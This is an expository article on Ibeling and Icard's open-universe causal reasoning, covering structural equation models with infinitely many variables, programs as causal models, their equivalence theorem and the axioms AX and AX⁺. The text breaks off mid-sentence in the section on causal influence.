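# Open-universe causal reasoning: Ibeling and Icard's causal models with infinitely many variables

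## Causal logic before 2019: finite lists of variables, and programs as causal models

A causal model formally describes how some quantities depend on others, precisely enough to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of them. The geneticist Sewall Wright used systems of equations for this purpose in the 1920s, social scientists adopted the method, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave it the form that most logicians study. Nearly all the theory assumes that the modeller lists a finite number of variables in advance. Open-universe causal reasoning drops this assumption because the number of objects is unknown, which makes the list of variables infinite. Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard developed a logic for this case in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019), drawing on the logic of structural equations and the study of computer programs as causal models.

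### Equations, interventions and conditionals

Take a lawn with an automatic sprinkler. R is 1 if it rained overnight and 0 if not, S is 1 if the sprinkler ran, and W is 1 if the grass is wet. The night was dry, and the controller runs the sprinkler exactly when there is no rain:

- R = 0
- S = 1 − R
- W = max(R, S)

This is a structural equation model (SEM), a causal model that gives each variable a function computing its value from other variables. A solution assigns every variable a value so that all the equations hold. The only solution here is no rain, sprinkler on and grass wet.

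An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values while the rest of the model works as before. In an SEM, this means replacing the equations for those variables with constants. Switching the sprinkler off by hand replaces S = 1 − R with S = 0, and in the new solution the grass is dry. R stays at 0 because switching the sprinkler off does not cause rain, although someone who only saw that it was off might conclude that it had rained.

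The conditional [α]β means that β would hold if the variables named in α were set to the values given in α. In the lawn model, [S=0]W=0 is true, and so is [R=1](S=0 ∧ W=1), where ∧ means "and". Joining conditionals with "and", "or" and "not" makes longer formulas.

Logicians typically ask whether such a language has sound and complete axioms, and how hard its satisfiability problem is. Axioms are sound for a class of models if they prove only statements true in every model of the class, and complete if they prove all of those statements. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some model makes a given formula true. For ordinary propositional logic this problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and a fast method would also give fast methods for many other problems. Undecidable problems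 are harder still, because no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

### The axioms of Galles, Pearl and Halpern

David Galles and Pearl introduced three of the central principles in the late 1990s and published a completeness theorem in 1998. The theorem relied on a strong assumption that the causal order of the variables was fixed beforehand, with axioms ruling out any influence against that order. Joseph Halpern removed this assumption in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (a conference paper of 1998 and a fuller journal article of 2000). He also noticed that Galles and Pearl stated their theorem for a language with only "and", although two of their axioms need "or" and "not", so the proofs have to use formulas outside the language. Halpern's language has all three connectives.

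In the notation used here, with → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", the main principles are these:

- Effectiveness: [α ∧ X=x] X=x. A variable that one sets to x has the value x.
- Composition: ([α]X=x ∧ [α]Y=y) → [α ∧ X=x] Y=y. If α would make X equal x anyway, then fixing X at x as well changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: ([α ∧ X=x]Y=y ∧ [α ∧ Y=y]X=x) → [α]Y=y. If fixing X at x yields Y=y, and fixing Y at y yields X=x, then Y equals y under α alone.
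- Recursiveness: (X₀ ⇝ X₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₖ₋₁ ⇝ Xₖ) → ¬(Xₖ ⇝ X₀). No chain of causal influence leads back to its start. The arrow ⇝ stands for influence, which Halpern calls "affects".

The lawn example illustrates composition. Rain would keep the sprinkler off and would wet the grass, so it would also wet the grass if someone disabled the sprinkler by hand.

Reversibility is less obvious, but an example of a model that violates it helps. Let the equations be X = Y and Y = X, with values 0 and 1. Fixing either variable at 1 makes the other 1, but with no intervention there are two solutions, all zeros and all ones, so nothing forces Y to be 1. Reversibility excludes such pairs of values, where each is supported only by the other. This problem never arises in acyclic models, where the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones, because solving the equations in that order gives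 exactly one solution. For these models reversibility follows from composition and recursiveness, and Halpern leaves it off the list.

Recursiveness is an infinite family of axioms, one for each length of chain. Halpern shows why with three variables in a ring, each taking the values 0, 1 or 2. Each variable equals 2 if its neighbour is 1, and 0 otherwise. No two variables influence each other, and every intervention leaves exactly one solution, but the influences form a cycle. The model therefore satisfies the axiom for pairs but violates the axiom for triples. Longer rings similarly violate the axiom for their own length while satisfying those for shorter chains.

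Halpern proved that effectiveness, composition and recursiveness are sound and complete for acyclic models, given propositional logic and two bookkeeping axioms that assign every variable exactly one value. He takes a formula that the axioms do not refute, extends it to a maximal consistent set of formulas, and uses that set to define the model's equations. Given values for all the other variables, the equation for X returns the value that the set assigns to X under the intervention fixing the others at those values. He then shows, by induction on the number of variables left free, that the resulting model makes exactly the formulas in the set true. This method requires a finite list of variables, because otherwise the intervention that fixes all the others cannot be written down and the induction has no base case.

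Satisfiability over one fixed finite list of variables can be decided in time proportional to the length of the formula, because there are only finitely many models and one can try them all. Three two-valued variables allow 4,096 systems of equations (acyclic or not), and ten allow 2⁵¹²⁰, which counts as a constant in this analysis. A more informative analysis treats the list as part of the input, and satisfiability in acyclic models is then NP-complete, the same as for propositional logic. Halpern also proved that only the variables occurring in the formula matter. A formula containing three variables out of a hundred has an acyclic model over the hundred exactly when it has one over the three.

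### Where the finite list does its work

Halpern called the assumption of finitely many variables "relatively innocuous". He had good reason where the satisfiability of a single formula is concerned, since any formula contains finitely many variables and the rest can be ignored, but the assumption does matter for other questions.

The definition of influence is one place where the list of variables must be finite. Halpern treats Y ⇝ Z as an abbreviation for a long disjunction, with a clause of the form [α]Z=z ∧ [α ∧ Y=y]Z=z′ for every set of other variables one might hold fixed, every choice of values for them, every value of Y, and every pair of different values of Z. The disjunction needs all these clauses because an influence may show up only when certain variables are held at certain values. In the lawn example, with the sprinkler working, the grass is wet whether it rains or not, so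 changing R alone never changes W. Rain still influences wetness, because it makes the grass wet when somebody holds the sprinkler off, as the clause [S=0]W=0 ∧ [S=0 ∧ R=1]W=1 states. Over an infinite list of variables, the disjunction has infinitely many clauses and is no longer a formula.

Halpern saw this and gave a repair in a footnote. One can replace the recursiveness axiom by all its individual instances, each a finite combination of conditionals. This saves the axiom, but there is still no formula for "Y affects Z", and therefore none for its denial. (The 2019 paper instead adds influence to the language as a symbol of its own.)

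Reversibility has the same problem once Halpern allows models with several solutions or none. These models need a second kind of conditional, ⟨α⟩β, which means "β holds in some solution after α". It is no longer enough that fixing X yields some solution with Y=y and fixing Y yields some solution with X=x, because those could be different solutions. Halpern's general axiom therefore requires the solutions to agree on every remaining variable in the model. It lists each of these variables, so with infinitely many it would be infinitely long. This matters less for acyclic models, where the short version is enough, but they still have the problem with influence.

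### An unknown number of aircraft

Ibeling and Icard use an example from artificial intelligence to show why an infinite list of variables is useful. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) presents a language for probability models in which the number of objects is uncertain. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007), an excerpt from Milch's doctoral thesis, works through the radar case, in which an unknown number of aircraft are flying in a region. Each aircraft's position and velocity depend on its position and velocity one time step earlier. The radar screen shows identical blips, some of them false alarms, and an aircraft may produce no blip at a given moment.

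Milch's program first draws the number of aircraft at random, then moves each aircraft forward step by step, generating blips and adding false ones. From the blips, one can infer which aircraft exist, what paths they took and whether any went unseen. The number of blips doesn't determine the number of aircraft, since ten blips could appear with three aircraft or with thirty.

These questions are about what the evidence supports. Ibeling and Icard ask causal questions about the same scene. If there were more than 100 aircraft, would the radar miss at least one? Given the blips on the screen, if there had been five more aircraft, would two of them have come dangerously close to each other? A model with variables for 50 aircraft cannot represent the first supposition. The modeller could draw up a longer list of variables for each new question, and Halpern's result about unmentioned variables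 suggests that some finite list is enough for any one formula. But Ibeling and Icard argue that one underlying model should serve for all such questions, without a new set of variables for each. They therefore include a variable for the position of the nth aircraft, for every number n, with the special value "undefined" when there is no such aircraft.

The complaint is fair, but the infinite list addresses only part of it. "At least one aircraft" is a statement about however many aircraft there are, and Ibeling and Icard themselves describe these queries as essentially first-order, meaning they need the quantifiers "some" and "all", which the conditionals [α]β lack.

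### Programs as causal models

Milch's model already has the form of a program, and a program can handle an unknown number of objects because a loop can run as many times as needed. In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard (2017) used programs as the causal models. In one of his examples, a student is prepared for an exam if they brought a pencil or if there are enough spare pencils for everyone who needs one. All the students are prepared, and the question is whether everyone would still have been prepared if five more students had come.

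Icard's program draws a number of students N, with no set maximum, then loops from 1 to N, determining whether each student brought a pencil and whether each is prepared. Whether everyone would still be prepared with five more students depends on whether some mechanism matches the supply of spare pencils to the number of students. If so, everyone stays prepared. Otherwise, the extra students probably exhaust the supply when spare pencils are few and students are forgetful. Learning that everyone was prepared also makes it more likely that the mechanism exists.

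Asking what would happen if a variable had a different value requires a definition of intervention for programs. Icard represents a program as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a tape that stores the values of infinitely many variables. To intervene on some of these variables, one writes their chosen values on the tape at the start, then runs the program but ignores any instruction to overwrite them. Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, gives a very small example. A program checks whether the first square of its tape holds a 1 and, if so, writes a 1 in the second. On a blank tape it writes nothing, but if one intervenes to hold the first square at 1, the second becomes 1 as well.

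Intervening on a program differs from intervening on equations, where one changes the system and looks for a new solution. As Icard puts it, "structural equations do not simulate; they describe". In a program, the order of events matters, and holding a variable fixed can disrupt the run at any point.

Alf, Bea and Cam are neighbours. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would each like to help, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. On hearing of the trouble each looks once, sees nobody helping, gets ready and sets off without looking again. Icard uses five two-valued variables: A (Alf is in trouble), B (Bea goes), C (Cam goes), D (Bea intends to go) and E (Cam intends to go). All start at 0. The program has four steps:

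1. If A is 1 and C is 0, set D to 1.
2. If A is 1 and B is 0, set E to 1.
3. Copy D into B.
4. Copy E into C.

| Step | Fixing A at 1 | Fixing A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 |
| 2 | B is 0, so E becomes 1 | B is 1, so E stays 0 |
| 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays at 1 (write ignored) |
| 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

So if Alf were in trouble, both would go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go. In symbols, [A](B ∧ C) is true and [A ∧ B]C is false. This is a counterexample to composition, which holds in every acyclic SEM and in the older philosophical theories that evaluate a conditional using the most similar possible worlds.

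An obvious objection is that "Bea is going" means one thing when Cam looks and another at the end, so the paradox disappears if each time has its own variable. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, grant this, but they think it too strict to require explicit times everywhere, since causal modellers do not usually include them. They add that one may not know the internal order of events in a black-box program. For example, an image generator given the prompt "cityscape" may produce a blue sky with clouds, but given "cityscape with a blue sky" it may produce no clouds. Their reply is a good reason to study the logic of arbitrary programs, but a weaker reason to call everything in that logic causal, because in the second column of the table Bea is on her way before anyone has looked, which is not how she came to be going in the first column.

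That logic is very weak. In the 2018 paper, [α]β means that every halting run of the program under the intervention α ends with β true, and ⟨α⟩β means that at least one does. Beyond propositional reasoning, which also applies inside the consequent, the only axioms that hold for all programs are [α]α, which corresponds to effectiveness, and [α](β → γ) → ([α]β → [α]γ). Ibeling and Icard proved these complete. For deterministic programs one adds ⟨α⟩β → [α]β, and for programs that halt under every intervention one adds [α]β → ⟨α⟩β.

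The completeness proof explains the weakness. A program can test whether an intervention is holding a variable fixed by trying to flip the variable and checking whether its value changed. Given any consistent formula, Ibeling and Icard write a program that tests every relevant variable in this way, works out which intervention is in force, and then writes the results that the formula requires for that intervention. The results for A and for A ∧ B are in separate branches of the code and need not be related, so no axiom can link them. The infinite tape does not cause the weakness, since the same axioms are complete for programs that use only a bounded number of variables.

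The same construction shows that satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is for acyclic equations. If any program makes a formula true, one of these simple branching programs does, and its length is at most polynomial in the length of the formula, so one can guess the program and check it in polynomial time. Ibeling also proved NP-completeness for a richer language that compares the probabilities of such conditionals in programs that use random bits.

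To check a conditional in a particular finite acyclic SEM, one puts in the constants and solves the equations in order. For programs, however, Ibeling and Icard showed that whenever α and β are compatible, no algorithm can decide, for every program and starting tape, whether the program halts with β true after the intervention α. This is consistent with the satisfiability result, because to show that a formula is satisfiable one can choose a program that is easy to analyze, whereas here the program is given.

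Having infinitely many variables makes a difference when one considers infinitely many conditionals together. For example, let f be a function that sends each number to a different number and that no program can compute. The requirement is that, for every n, setting Xₙ to 1 switches on X_f(n) and nothing else. For any finite part of this requirement, some program meets it, but no program meets the whole requirement, since one could run that program to compute f. The axioms are therefore complete for reasoning from finitely many assumptions but not from infinitely many.

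Ibeling and Icard ended the 2018 paper with several directions for further work. One was to study programs in which every variable has a time and depends on no later variable. The program for Alf's neighbours is not in that class, because going and intending to go influence each other. A year later, restrictions of this kind allowed them to bring programs and equations together.

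## The 2019 models: equations and programs over infinitely many variables

The 2019 paper starts from a fixed, countably infinite set of variables, which can be numbered X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. The number of variables that describe real objects is unknown and can differ from one supposition to the next, while the list stays the same. Ibeling and Icard use the value "undefined" for aircraft that don't exist. This has a precedent in BLOG, where Milch lets the observed colour of a ball drawn from an urn default to "null" if the urn is empty.

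### Equations with a starting point

In a finite acyclic model, at least one variable depends on no other, so one can start there and solve the equations in order. An infinite model may have no such place to start. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, give a simple example with values 0 and 1:

X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, X₃ = X₄, …

No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, but the equations have two solutions, all zeros and all ones. Fixing X₅ at 1 makes X₁ to X₄ equal 1, but the variables from X₆ onwards can still be all zeros or all ones. Peters and Halpern add a more complicated chain, in which each variable is half the next one if the next one is even, and three times it plus one if it is odd. The sequences 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … and 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, … are both solutions. Working out the effect of an intervention on such a model may be extremely hard.

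Ibeling and Icard exclude these chains with a time map t, which assigns each variable a natural number. Their structural equation model consists of a time map and a function f_X for each variable X, where f_X may depend only on variables with smaller numbers. That is, if two assignments v and v′ agree on every Y with t(Y) < t(X), then f_X(v) = f_X(v′). The first chain would require t(X₁) > t(X₂) > t(X₃) > …, which is impossible because natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The reverse chain, where X₁ is a constant and each later variable copies the one before, is allowed, with t(Xₙ) = n. Variables at the earliest time have constant equations, and their values determine the variables at the next time, and so on, so a model has at most one solution.

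Infinitely many variables can have the same time, so a variable at time 1 can depend on infinitely many variables at time 0. In a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats one pattern of dependencies at every time step, each variable depends on only finitely many others.

The time map is slightly stricter than necessary. Suppose a flight can last any number of steps. Let Xₙ be the aircraft's position at step n, which depends on Xₙ₋₁, and let L be its position at the final step. Each Xₙ can influence L, so the time map must assign L a larger number than every Xₙ, and no natural number is large enough. Yet L has a definite value once one knows the length of the flight. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) relaxed the definition to allow any well-order, an ordering in which every nonempty set of variables has a first member, so L can come after the whole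 infinite sequence.

Interventions work as in the finite case, by replacing equations with constants. An intervention can now fix infinitely many variables, such as the altitude of every aircraft, but the α in a conditional [α]β can still include only finitely many.

### Equations that a computer can evaluate

To compare equations with programs, Ibeling and Icard consider only computable SEMs, in which a single procedure evaluates all the equations. The procedure takes the name of a variable and an infinite tape listing a value for every variable, then halts and outputs the value given by the named variable's equation. The time map must also be computable.

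Requiring a single procedure to compute all the equations rules out some models whose equations are each computable. For example, let Xₙ equal 1 if the nth computer program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Each equation is just a constant, so some trivial program computes it, but no single procedure computes them all, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

A procedure that halts has read only a finite part of its tape. How much it reads can depend on what it finds, with no limit set in advance, and this is how one equation can depend on infinitely many variables. The following radar model, which is not in Ibeling and Icard's paper, illustrates the point. Suppose that the radar can track at most 100 aircraft:

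- N, at time 0, is the number of aircraft. Its equation is N = 40.
- Dₖ, at time 1, records whether the radar detects the kth aircraft. It is "undefined" if k > N, 1 if k ≤ N and k ≤ 100, and 0 otherwise.
- M, at time 2, is 1 if the radar misses at least one aircraft, and 0 if not.

The procedure for M reads N, then reads D₁ to D_N, and returns 1 if it finds a 0 among them.

| Intervention | Detections | M |
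|---|---|---|
| None | D₁ to D₄₀ are 1 | 0 |
| N = 105 | D₁ to D₁₀₀ are 1, D₁₀₁ to D₁₀₅ are 0 | 1 |
| D₇ = 0 | D₇ is 0, the rest of D₁ to D₄₀ are 1 | 1 |
| D₅₀ = 1 | D₁ to D₄₀ are 1, and so is D₅₀ | 0 |

The second row is an instance of the claim that the radar would miss at least one of more than 100 aircraft. In the last row, the intervention gives a value to an aircraft that doesn't exist. The definitions permit this, and it has no effect on M in this model because the procedure stops at D₄₀. M still depends on every Dₖ, because when N is set to k and the other detections are set to 1, M depends only on Dₖ.

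If N is removed from the model and M is 1 exactly when some Dₖ is 0, no procedure can compute M, because the definition requires it to halt on every computable tape. A search through D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on for a 0 never halts if there is none. Any procedure that correctly returns 0 on a tape where every Dₖ is 1 does so after reading finitely many squares, so it also returns 0, wrongly, on a tape that differs only in having a 0 further along. Stopping at the first "undefined" doesn't solve this, because the procedure must also halt on computable tapes with no "undefined" on them, which the model would never produce by itself.

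Letting N take any whole number as its value is an idealization, since Turing machines normally use a finite alphabet, and M's dependence on infinitely many variables relies heavily on it. If every variable had finitely many possible values and the procedure for M halted on every tape, then by König's lemma there would be a fixed limit on how many squares it reads, so M would depend on only finitely many variables. Ibeling and Icard require halting only on computable tapes, which allows exceptions, but these are contrived.

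### Programs that write each variable once

The 2018 programs could overwrite their variables and gave a result by halting. A simulation model in the 2019 paper is a deterministic Turing machine with a work tape for calculations and a variable tape with one square per variable. These squares start blank, and the program can write on each at most once but read it any number of times. The program runs forever because it has infinitely many squares to fill, and it has a solution if it eventually writes a value in every square.

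Under an intervention, the program runs as if the fixed squares had held their assigned values from the start. The machine can't write infinitely many values before it begins, so it looks up each square when it gets there and alternates between running the original program and filling in the fixed squares. Two models, whether programs or SEMs, are equivalent if they have the same solutions under every computable intervention.

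Composition, the principle that failed for Alf's neighbours, can still fail when a program writes each value only once. The program can detect an intervention by finding a value in a square where it has not yet written. Suppose a program first reads the square for X. If the square is blank, the program writes 1 for both X and Y. Otherwise, it writes 0 for Y. All other variables get 0 in either case. Without an intervention, Y is 1, but fixing X at 1, the value it would have had anyway, makes Y equal 0.

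Ibeling and Icard call a program functional if, whenever it has a solution v under some intervention, fixing any further variables, even infinitely many, at their values in v leaves the solution unchanged.

They call a program monotone if some computable time map gives X a smaller number than Y whenever X influences Y. Here X influences Y if, under some intervention on other variables, changing X changes Y. The program just described is trivially monotone. Y is 0 whether one fixes X at 0 or at 1, so X does not influence Y in this sense, even though the program treats Y differently depending on whether X is fixed.

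A program can also be functional without being monotone. One example applies the rule from Halpern's ring (2 if the neighbour is 1, otherwise 0) along an endless chain, with Xₙ₊₁ as the neighbour of Xₙ. The rule never produces a 1, so a program can compute Xₙ by checking only whether an intervention has fixed Xₙ₊₁ at 1. This program is functional and has exactly one solution under every intervention. But each variable influences the one before it, so no time map exists. Monotonicity therefore excludes some well-behaved programs as well as those with circular influences.

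### Why the two classes match

In their first theorem, Ibeling and Icard prove that every computable SEM is equivalent to a program that is functional and monotone and has a solution under every computable intervention. Conversely, every such program is equivalent to a computable SEM.

To turn equations into a program, one writes a loop that goes through all the variables and runs the following routine, Calc, on each variable X:

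1. If the square for X already holds a value, stop.
2. Otherwise, start the procedure that evaluates the equation for X. When it reads a variable Y whose square holds a value, supply that value.
3. When it reads a variable Y whose square is blank and t(Y) < t(X), run Calc on Y and supply the result.
4. When it reads a variable Y whose square is blank and t(Y) ≥ t(X), supply any value, say 0.
5. Write the procedure's output in the square for X.

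In the radar model, if the loop starts with M, the procedure first reads N. Because N is blank and comes before M, Calc fills in N = 40. The procedure then reads D₁ to D₄₀, and Calc fills in each one using this value of N. Finally, M gets the value 0.

The fourth step doesn't affect the value computed for X, because the equation for X doesn't depend on Y. It is needed because a procedure can read a value that makes no difference to its answer. If the procedure for X reads Y and ignores it, while Y copies X, then without this step Calc would go back and forth between X and Y forever. To apply the step, the program must be able to compute t. Each nested call of Calc goes to an earlier time, so the nesting ends. Since the procedure for each equation also halts, Calc halts.

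Under an intervention, the fixed squares already hold their values. Calc skips them and uses their values to compute the other variables, as if constants had replaced the fixed variables' equations, so the program and the equations have the same solutions. The program is functional because fixing a variable at its value in the solution of an SEM does not change that solution. It is monotone because it has the same influences as the equations.

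The other direction requires an equation for each variable of a given program. The equation for X takes a tape of values v, runs the program with every variable except X fixed at its value in v, and returns whatever the program writes for X. The program writes a value for X because it has a solution under every computable intervention.

This equation depends only on variables earlier than X. To prove this, suppose that v and v′ agree on all earlier variables but lead the program to write different values for X. The two runs together read only finitely many squares before writing X. Starting from v, change the later or simultaneous variables among those squares to their values in v′, one at a time. After the last change, the program writes the same value for X as it does on v′, so one of the changes must have altered X. The variable changed at that point influences X without being earlier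 than it, which contradicts monotonicity. Ibeling and Icard prove a lemma with the same one-at-a-time argument. The argument works only because the runs read finitely many squares, since otherwise there might be no single change that alters X.

It remains to show that the solutions agree. Let v be the program's solution under some intervention, and let X be any variable that the intervention leaves free. Because the program is functional, fixing all the other variables at their values in v changes nothing, so the program still writes X's value in v. That is also what the equation for X returns, so v satisfies the equation. This holds for every free variable, which makes v a solution of the equations under the same intervention, and the time map allows no other. (Ibeling and Icard finish by induction over the times, but uniqueness is enough.)

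This step needs functionality. For the earlier program that writes 0 for Y when X is fixed, the construction yields the equations X = 1 and Y = 0, but the program makes both variables 1 when it runs without intervention.

The theorem concerns only solutions, so programs that reach the same solutions in a different order or at a different speed correspond to the same equations. There is no general test for whether a program belongs to the class. Given any program P, one can write a simulation that sets Xₙ to 0 if P hasn't halted within n steps and gets stuck if it has. This simulation belongs to the class exactly when P never halts, so a general test would solve the halting problem. For a program that one can only use as a black box, one has to argue for membership from what one knows about how it works.

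### Adding probability

The models so far are deterministic, but the aircraft example involves chance. To add chance to an SEM, one gives some variables, the external inputs, a probability distribution, and the equations determine the distribution of the rest. A program instead gets an extra tape of random bits, which it can read but not change. In both cases, fixing the random inputs gives a deterministic model, and the probability of a conditional is the probability of the inputs that make it true. To work out what would have happened with five more aircraft given certain blips, one keeps the inputs that produce those blips, raises N by five in each case and runs the model again.

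In 2020, Ibeling and Icard extended the equivalence between causal models and programs to models with random inputs. The external inputs of their computable models are infinitely many independent fair coin flips. They state that these flips are as general as any computable probability space, including the standard continuous distributions. For every such model, there is a program that gives the same probability distribution over the variables under every computable intervention, and vice versa. The proof fixes the sequence of flips and applies the 2019 construction.

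Ibeling had earlier described a program that reads random bits until it finds a 1. It halts with probability 1, but never halts on an endless run of zeros. Banning such programs would rule out events with a probability of 1/3, because a limited number of coin flips can only produce probabilities whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/8. It would also rule out drawing a number of aircraft with no maximum. The conditions on programs therefore have to hold with probability 1 rather than for every sequence of random bits. Ibeling's result for the general logic of programs suggests that little is lost, since programs that halt with probability 1 under every intervention obey the same principles as those that always halt, apart from a set of sequences with probability zero.

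### What the models cover and what they exclude

Ibeling and Icard say their class of programs covers Bayesian networks, their dynamic versions, feedforward neural networks (where signals pass from layer to layer without returning), standard dynamic programming algorithms, and programs in the common probabilistic programming languages, such as the BLOG program for radar. They don't prove this case by case, and the last claim is too broad as stated, because the program for Alf's neighbours is easy to write in a general-purpose probabilistic language but is not functional.

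A harder case comes from the BLOG group's own *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005). In these networks, each dependency has a condition under which it is active, and there may be cycles as well as infinitely many variables. For example, two aircraft fly together, a variable Z determines which one leads, and the follower copies the leader's heading. The equations have a clear order for each value of Z, but each aircraft's heading influences the other's under some value of Z. The 2019 definition excludes this model because it requires one time map that works for all values. The modeller can avoid this by using the leader's heading and the follower's heading as the variables instead.

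A program can belong to the class without being a correct causal model of anything. Ibeling and Icard ask only what structure would make a program a candidate, and they note that there should be some reason to think its parameters match the process that produced the data.

The time map excludes feedback loops. Economists and others use equations with loops to describe systems in equilibrium, and Ibeling and Icard accept that such equations may have good causal interpretations. They leave them out because a step-by-step process that generates data can't always reproduce what the equations describe.

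Continuous time doesn't fit either. If Xₛ is the state of a system at time s, for every real number s, then changing Xₛ generally affects all later states, and there is no first moment after the start. There are also uncountably many of these variables. A modeller can cut time into small steps, which gives a model with a time map, but Peters and Halpern object that this requires new approximate equations for each system and a check that the results don't depend on the step size. They instead give up equations and specify the outcomes of interventions directly.

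The last exclusion covers programs that get stuck under some interventions. Ibeling and Icard considered allowing them, together with equations whose procedures may fail to halt. Equations can still be turned into programs, but they report simple counterexamples to the converse. One can build such a counterexample from a program that checks whether an intervention has fixed X or Y at 0. If it has, the program writes 0 in every remaining square, and otherwise it writes nothing and runs forever. Fixing either X or Y at 0 therefore gives a solution with all zeros. In any equivalent set of equations, all zeros must satisfy the equation for Y, because they are a solution when X is fixed, and the equation for X, because they are a solution when Y is fixed. They must also satisfy the equations for all the other variables. All zeros would then solve the equations with no intervention, but the program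 has no solution in that case.

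## Axioms, causal influence and complexity: the 2019 results and the 2021 revision

Computable equations and the matching programs have the same solutions, so they make the same conditionals true and the same axioms apply to both. Ibeling and Icard state the axioms for variables with two values, writing X for X=1 and ¬X for X=0. In a conditional [α]β, α fixes the values of finitely many variables, and β is any combination of variables with "and", "or" and "not". For example, if α is X ∧ ¬Y, it sets X to 1 and Y to 0. If α is empty, the conditional describes the model without intervention. Conditionals can be combined with the same connectives but cannot be nested.

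### The axioms for conditionals

The system AX consists of ordinary propositional logic and six principles:

- RW: from β → β′, infer [α]β → [α]β′. Whatever follows logically from a result of an intervention is also a result of it.
- R: [α]α. An intervention succeeds. With RW, this gives effectiveness.
- K: [α](β → γ) → ([α]β → [α]γ). One can reason with "if" among the results of a single intervention.
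- F/D: [α]¬β ↔ ¬[α]β. Every intervention leaves exactly one solution, so ¬β holds in it exactly when β fails.
- C: ([α]β ∧ [α]γ) → [α ∧ β]γ, where β fixes variables as α does. This is composition.
- Rec: recursiveness, in a form that does without the symbol ⇝.

Rec is easier to state using witnesses. The formula [α ∧ X]Y ∧ [α ∧ ¬X]¬Y is a witness that X influences Y, because changing X under α changes Y. The formula with Y and ¬Y exchanged is also a witness. Under Rec, if there are witnesses that X₁ influences X₂, that X₂ influences X₃, and so on up to Xₖ, then there is no witness that Xₖ influences X₁. Each witness can have its own α. This is essentially the repair from Halpern's footnote.

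All the axioms except C and Rec already held for deterministic programs that always halt. For programs that do not halt under some interventions, the right-to-left direction of F/D fails, because under those interventions no solution satisfies either β or ¬β. Ibeling and Icard leave the axioms for those programs to later work.

Reversibility again follows from the other axioms. Suppose that [α ∧ X]Y and [α ∧ Y]X hold but [α]Y does not. F/D gives [α]¬Y. If [α]X held, C would give [α ∧ X]¬Y, which contradicts the first assumption, so [α]¬X holds. From [α]¬X and [α]¬Y, C gives both [α ∧ ¬X]¬Y and [α ∧ ¬Y]¬X. Together with the two assumptions, these show that X influences Y and Y influences X, which contradicts Rec.

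AX also contains every principle about counterfactuals in Ilya Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm, which determines which causal quantities one can calculate from given data. Ibeling and Icard take this as some support for treating programs as causal models on a par with equations. The support is limited because they required the programs to be functional and monotone, which comes close to assuming C and Rec.

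### From a formula to a model

Theorem 2 states that AX is sound and complete for conditionals. To prove completeness, Ibeling and Icard take any formula φ that AX does not refute and build an SEM that makes it true:

1. Extend φ to a maximal consistent set Γ of formulas, using only the variables in φ.
2. Put X before Y whenever Γ contains a witness that X influences Y. Rec rules out cycles, so some ordering of the variables respects all these demands. Number the variables in that order to get the time map.
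3. For each variable X and each choice α of values for the variables before it, Γ contains exactly one of [α]X and [α]¬X, by F/D. Let the equation for X return the corresponding value.
4. Let every variable outside φ be constantly 0.

For example, let φ state that X is false, that setting X true would make Y true, and that setting X false would make Y false. Γ then contains a witness that X influences Y, so X comes before Y. The equations are X = 0 and Y = X.

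We must still check that the model agrees with Γ about interventions other than those used to define the equations. Suppose Γ contains [α]X, where α leaves X free, and let α′ list the values that the variables before X take under α. By C, Γ also contains [α ∧ α′]X. Any variable that α fixes but α′ doesn't list comes after X. Dropping it can't change X, since otherwise Γ would contain a witness that a later variable influences an earlier one. So Γ contains [α′]X, which is the formula used to define the equation for X.

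This construction works with infinitely many variables because it fixes only variables that appear in the formula, whereas Halpern's fixes all the other variables in the model at once. But only finitely many variables have any effect in the resulting model. No single formula about conditionals can require infinitely many variables to have an effect, and for two-valued variables AX proves exactly the same formulas as the finite acyclic logic. Having infinitely many variables matters only for reasoning from infinitely many assumptions and for reasoning about causal influence.

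### Infinitely many assumptions

For every number i, take the assumption that Xᵢ₊₁ controls Xᵢ:

[Xᵢ₊₁]Xᵢ ∧ [¬Xᵢ₊₁]¬Xᵢ

Any finite set of these assumptions has a model. If the largest index among them is 50, let X₅₀ be constantly 0 and let each earlier variable copy the next one. The full set has no model, because it describes the kind of endless chain that time maps exclude.

The language is therefore not compact. A proof uses only finitely many assumptions, so no sound system can derive a contradiction from this set, and Ibeling and Icard conclude that AX is complete only for finite sets of assumptions. The 2018 logic of programs had the same limitation, but there the reason was that no program could compute the required pattern of effects. Here the pattern is trivial to compute, and the time map alone rules it out. Replacing the time map with any well-order, as in the 2020 paper, would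 still rule out the pattern, since a well-order has no infinite descending sequence either.

### Influence as a symbol of its own

When the list of variables is infinite, the disjunction that defined X ⇝ Y is no longer a formula, and no other formula can replace it. Any formula about conditionals omits some variable Z. In one model, every variable is constantly 0. A second model is the same except that Y = X ∧ Z. Every intervention that leaves Z alone has the same result in both models, so the formula has the same truth value in both. Yet X influences Y only in the second model, where fixing Z at 1 makes Y equal to X.

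Ibeling and Icard therefore add X ⇝ Y to the language as a basic statement. The system AX⁺ has two further axioms:

- Wit: ([α ∧ X]Y ∧ [α ∧ ¬X]¬Y) → X ⇝ Y, and the same with Y and ¬Y exchanged.
- Rec⁺: (X₁ ⇝ X₂ ∧ … ∧ Xₖ₋₁ ⇝ Xₖ) → ¬(Xₖ ⇝ X₁).

By Wit, a witness proves influence. No axiom leads back from influence to a witness, because the variables that reveal the influence may be ones that the formula never mentions. Consider this formula:

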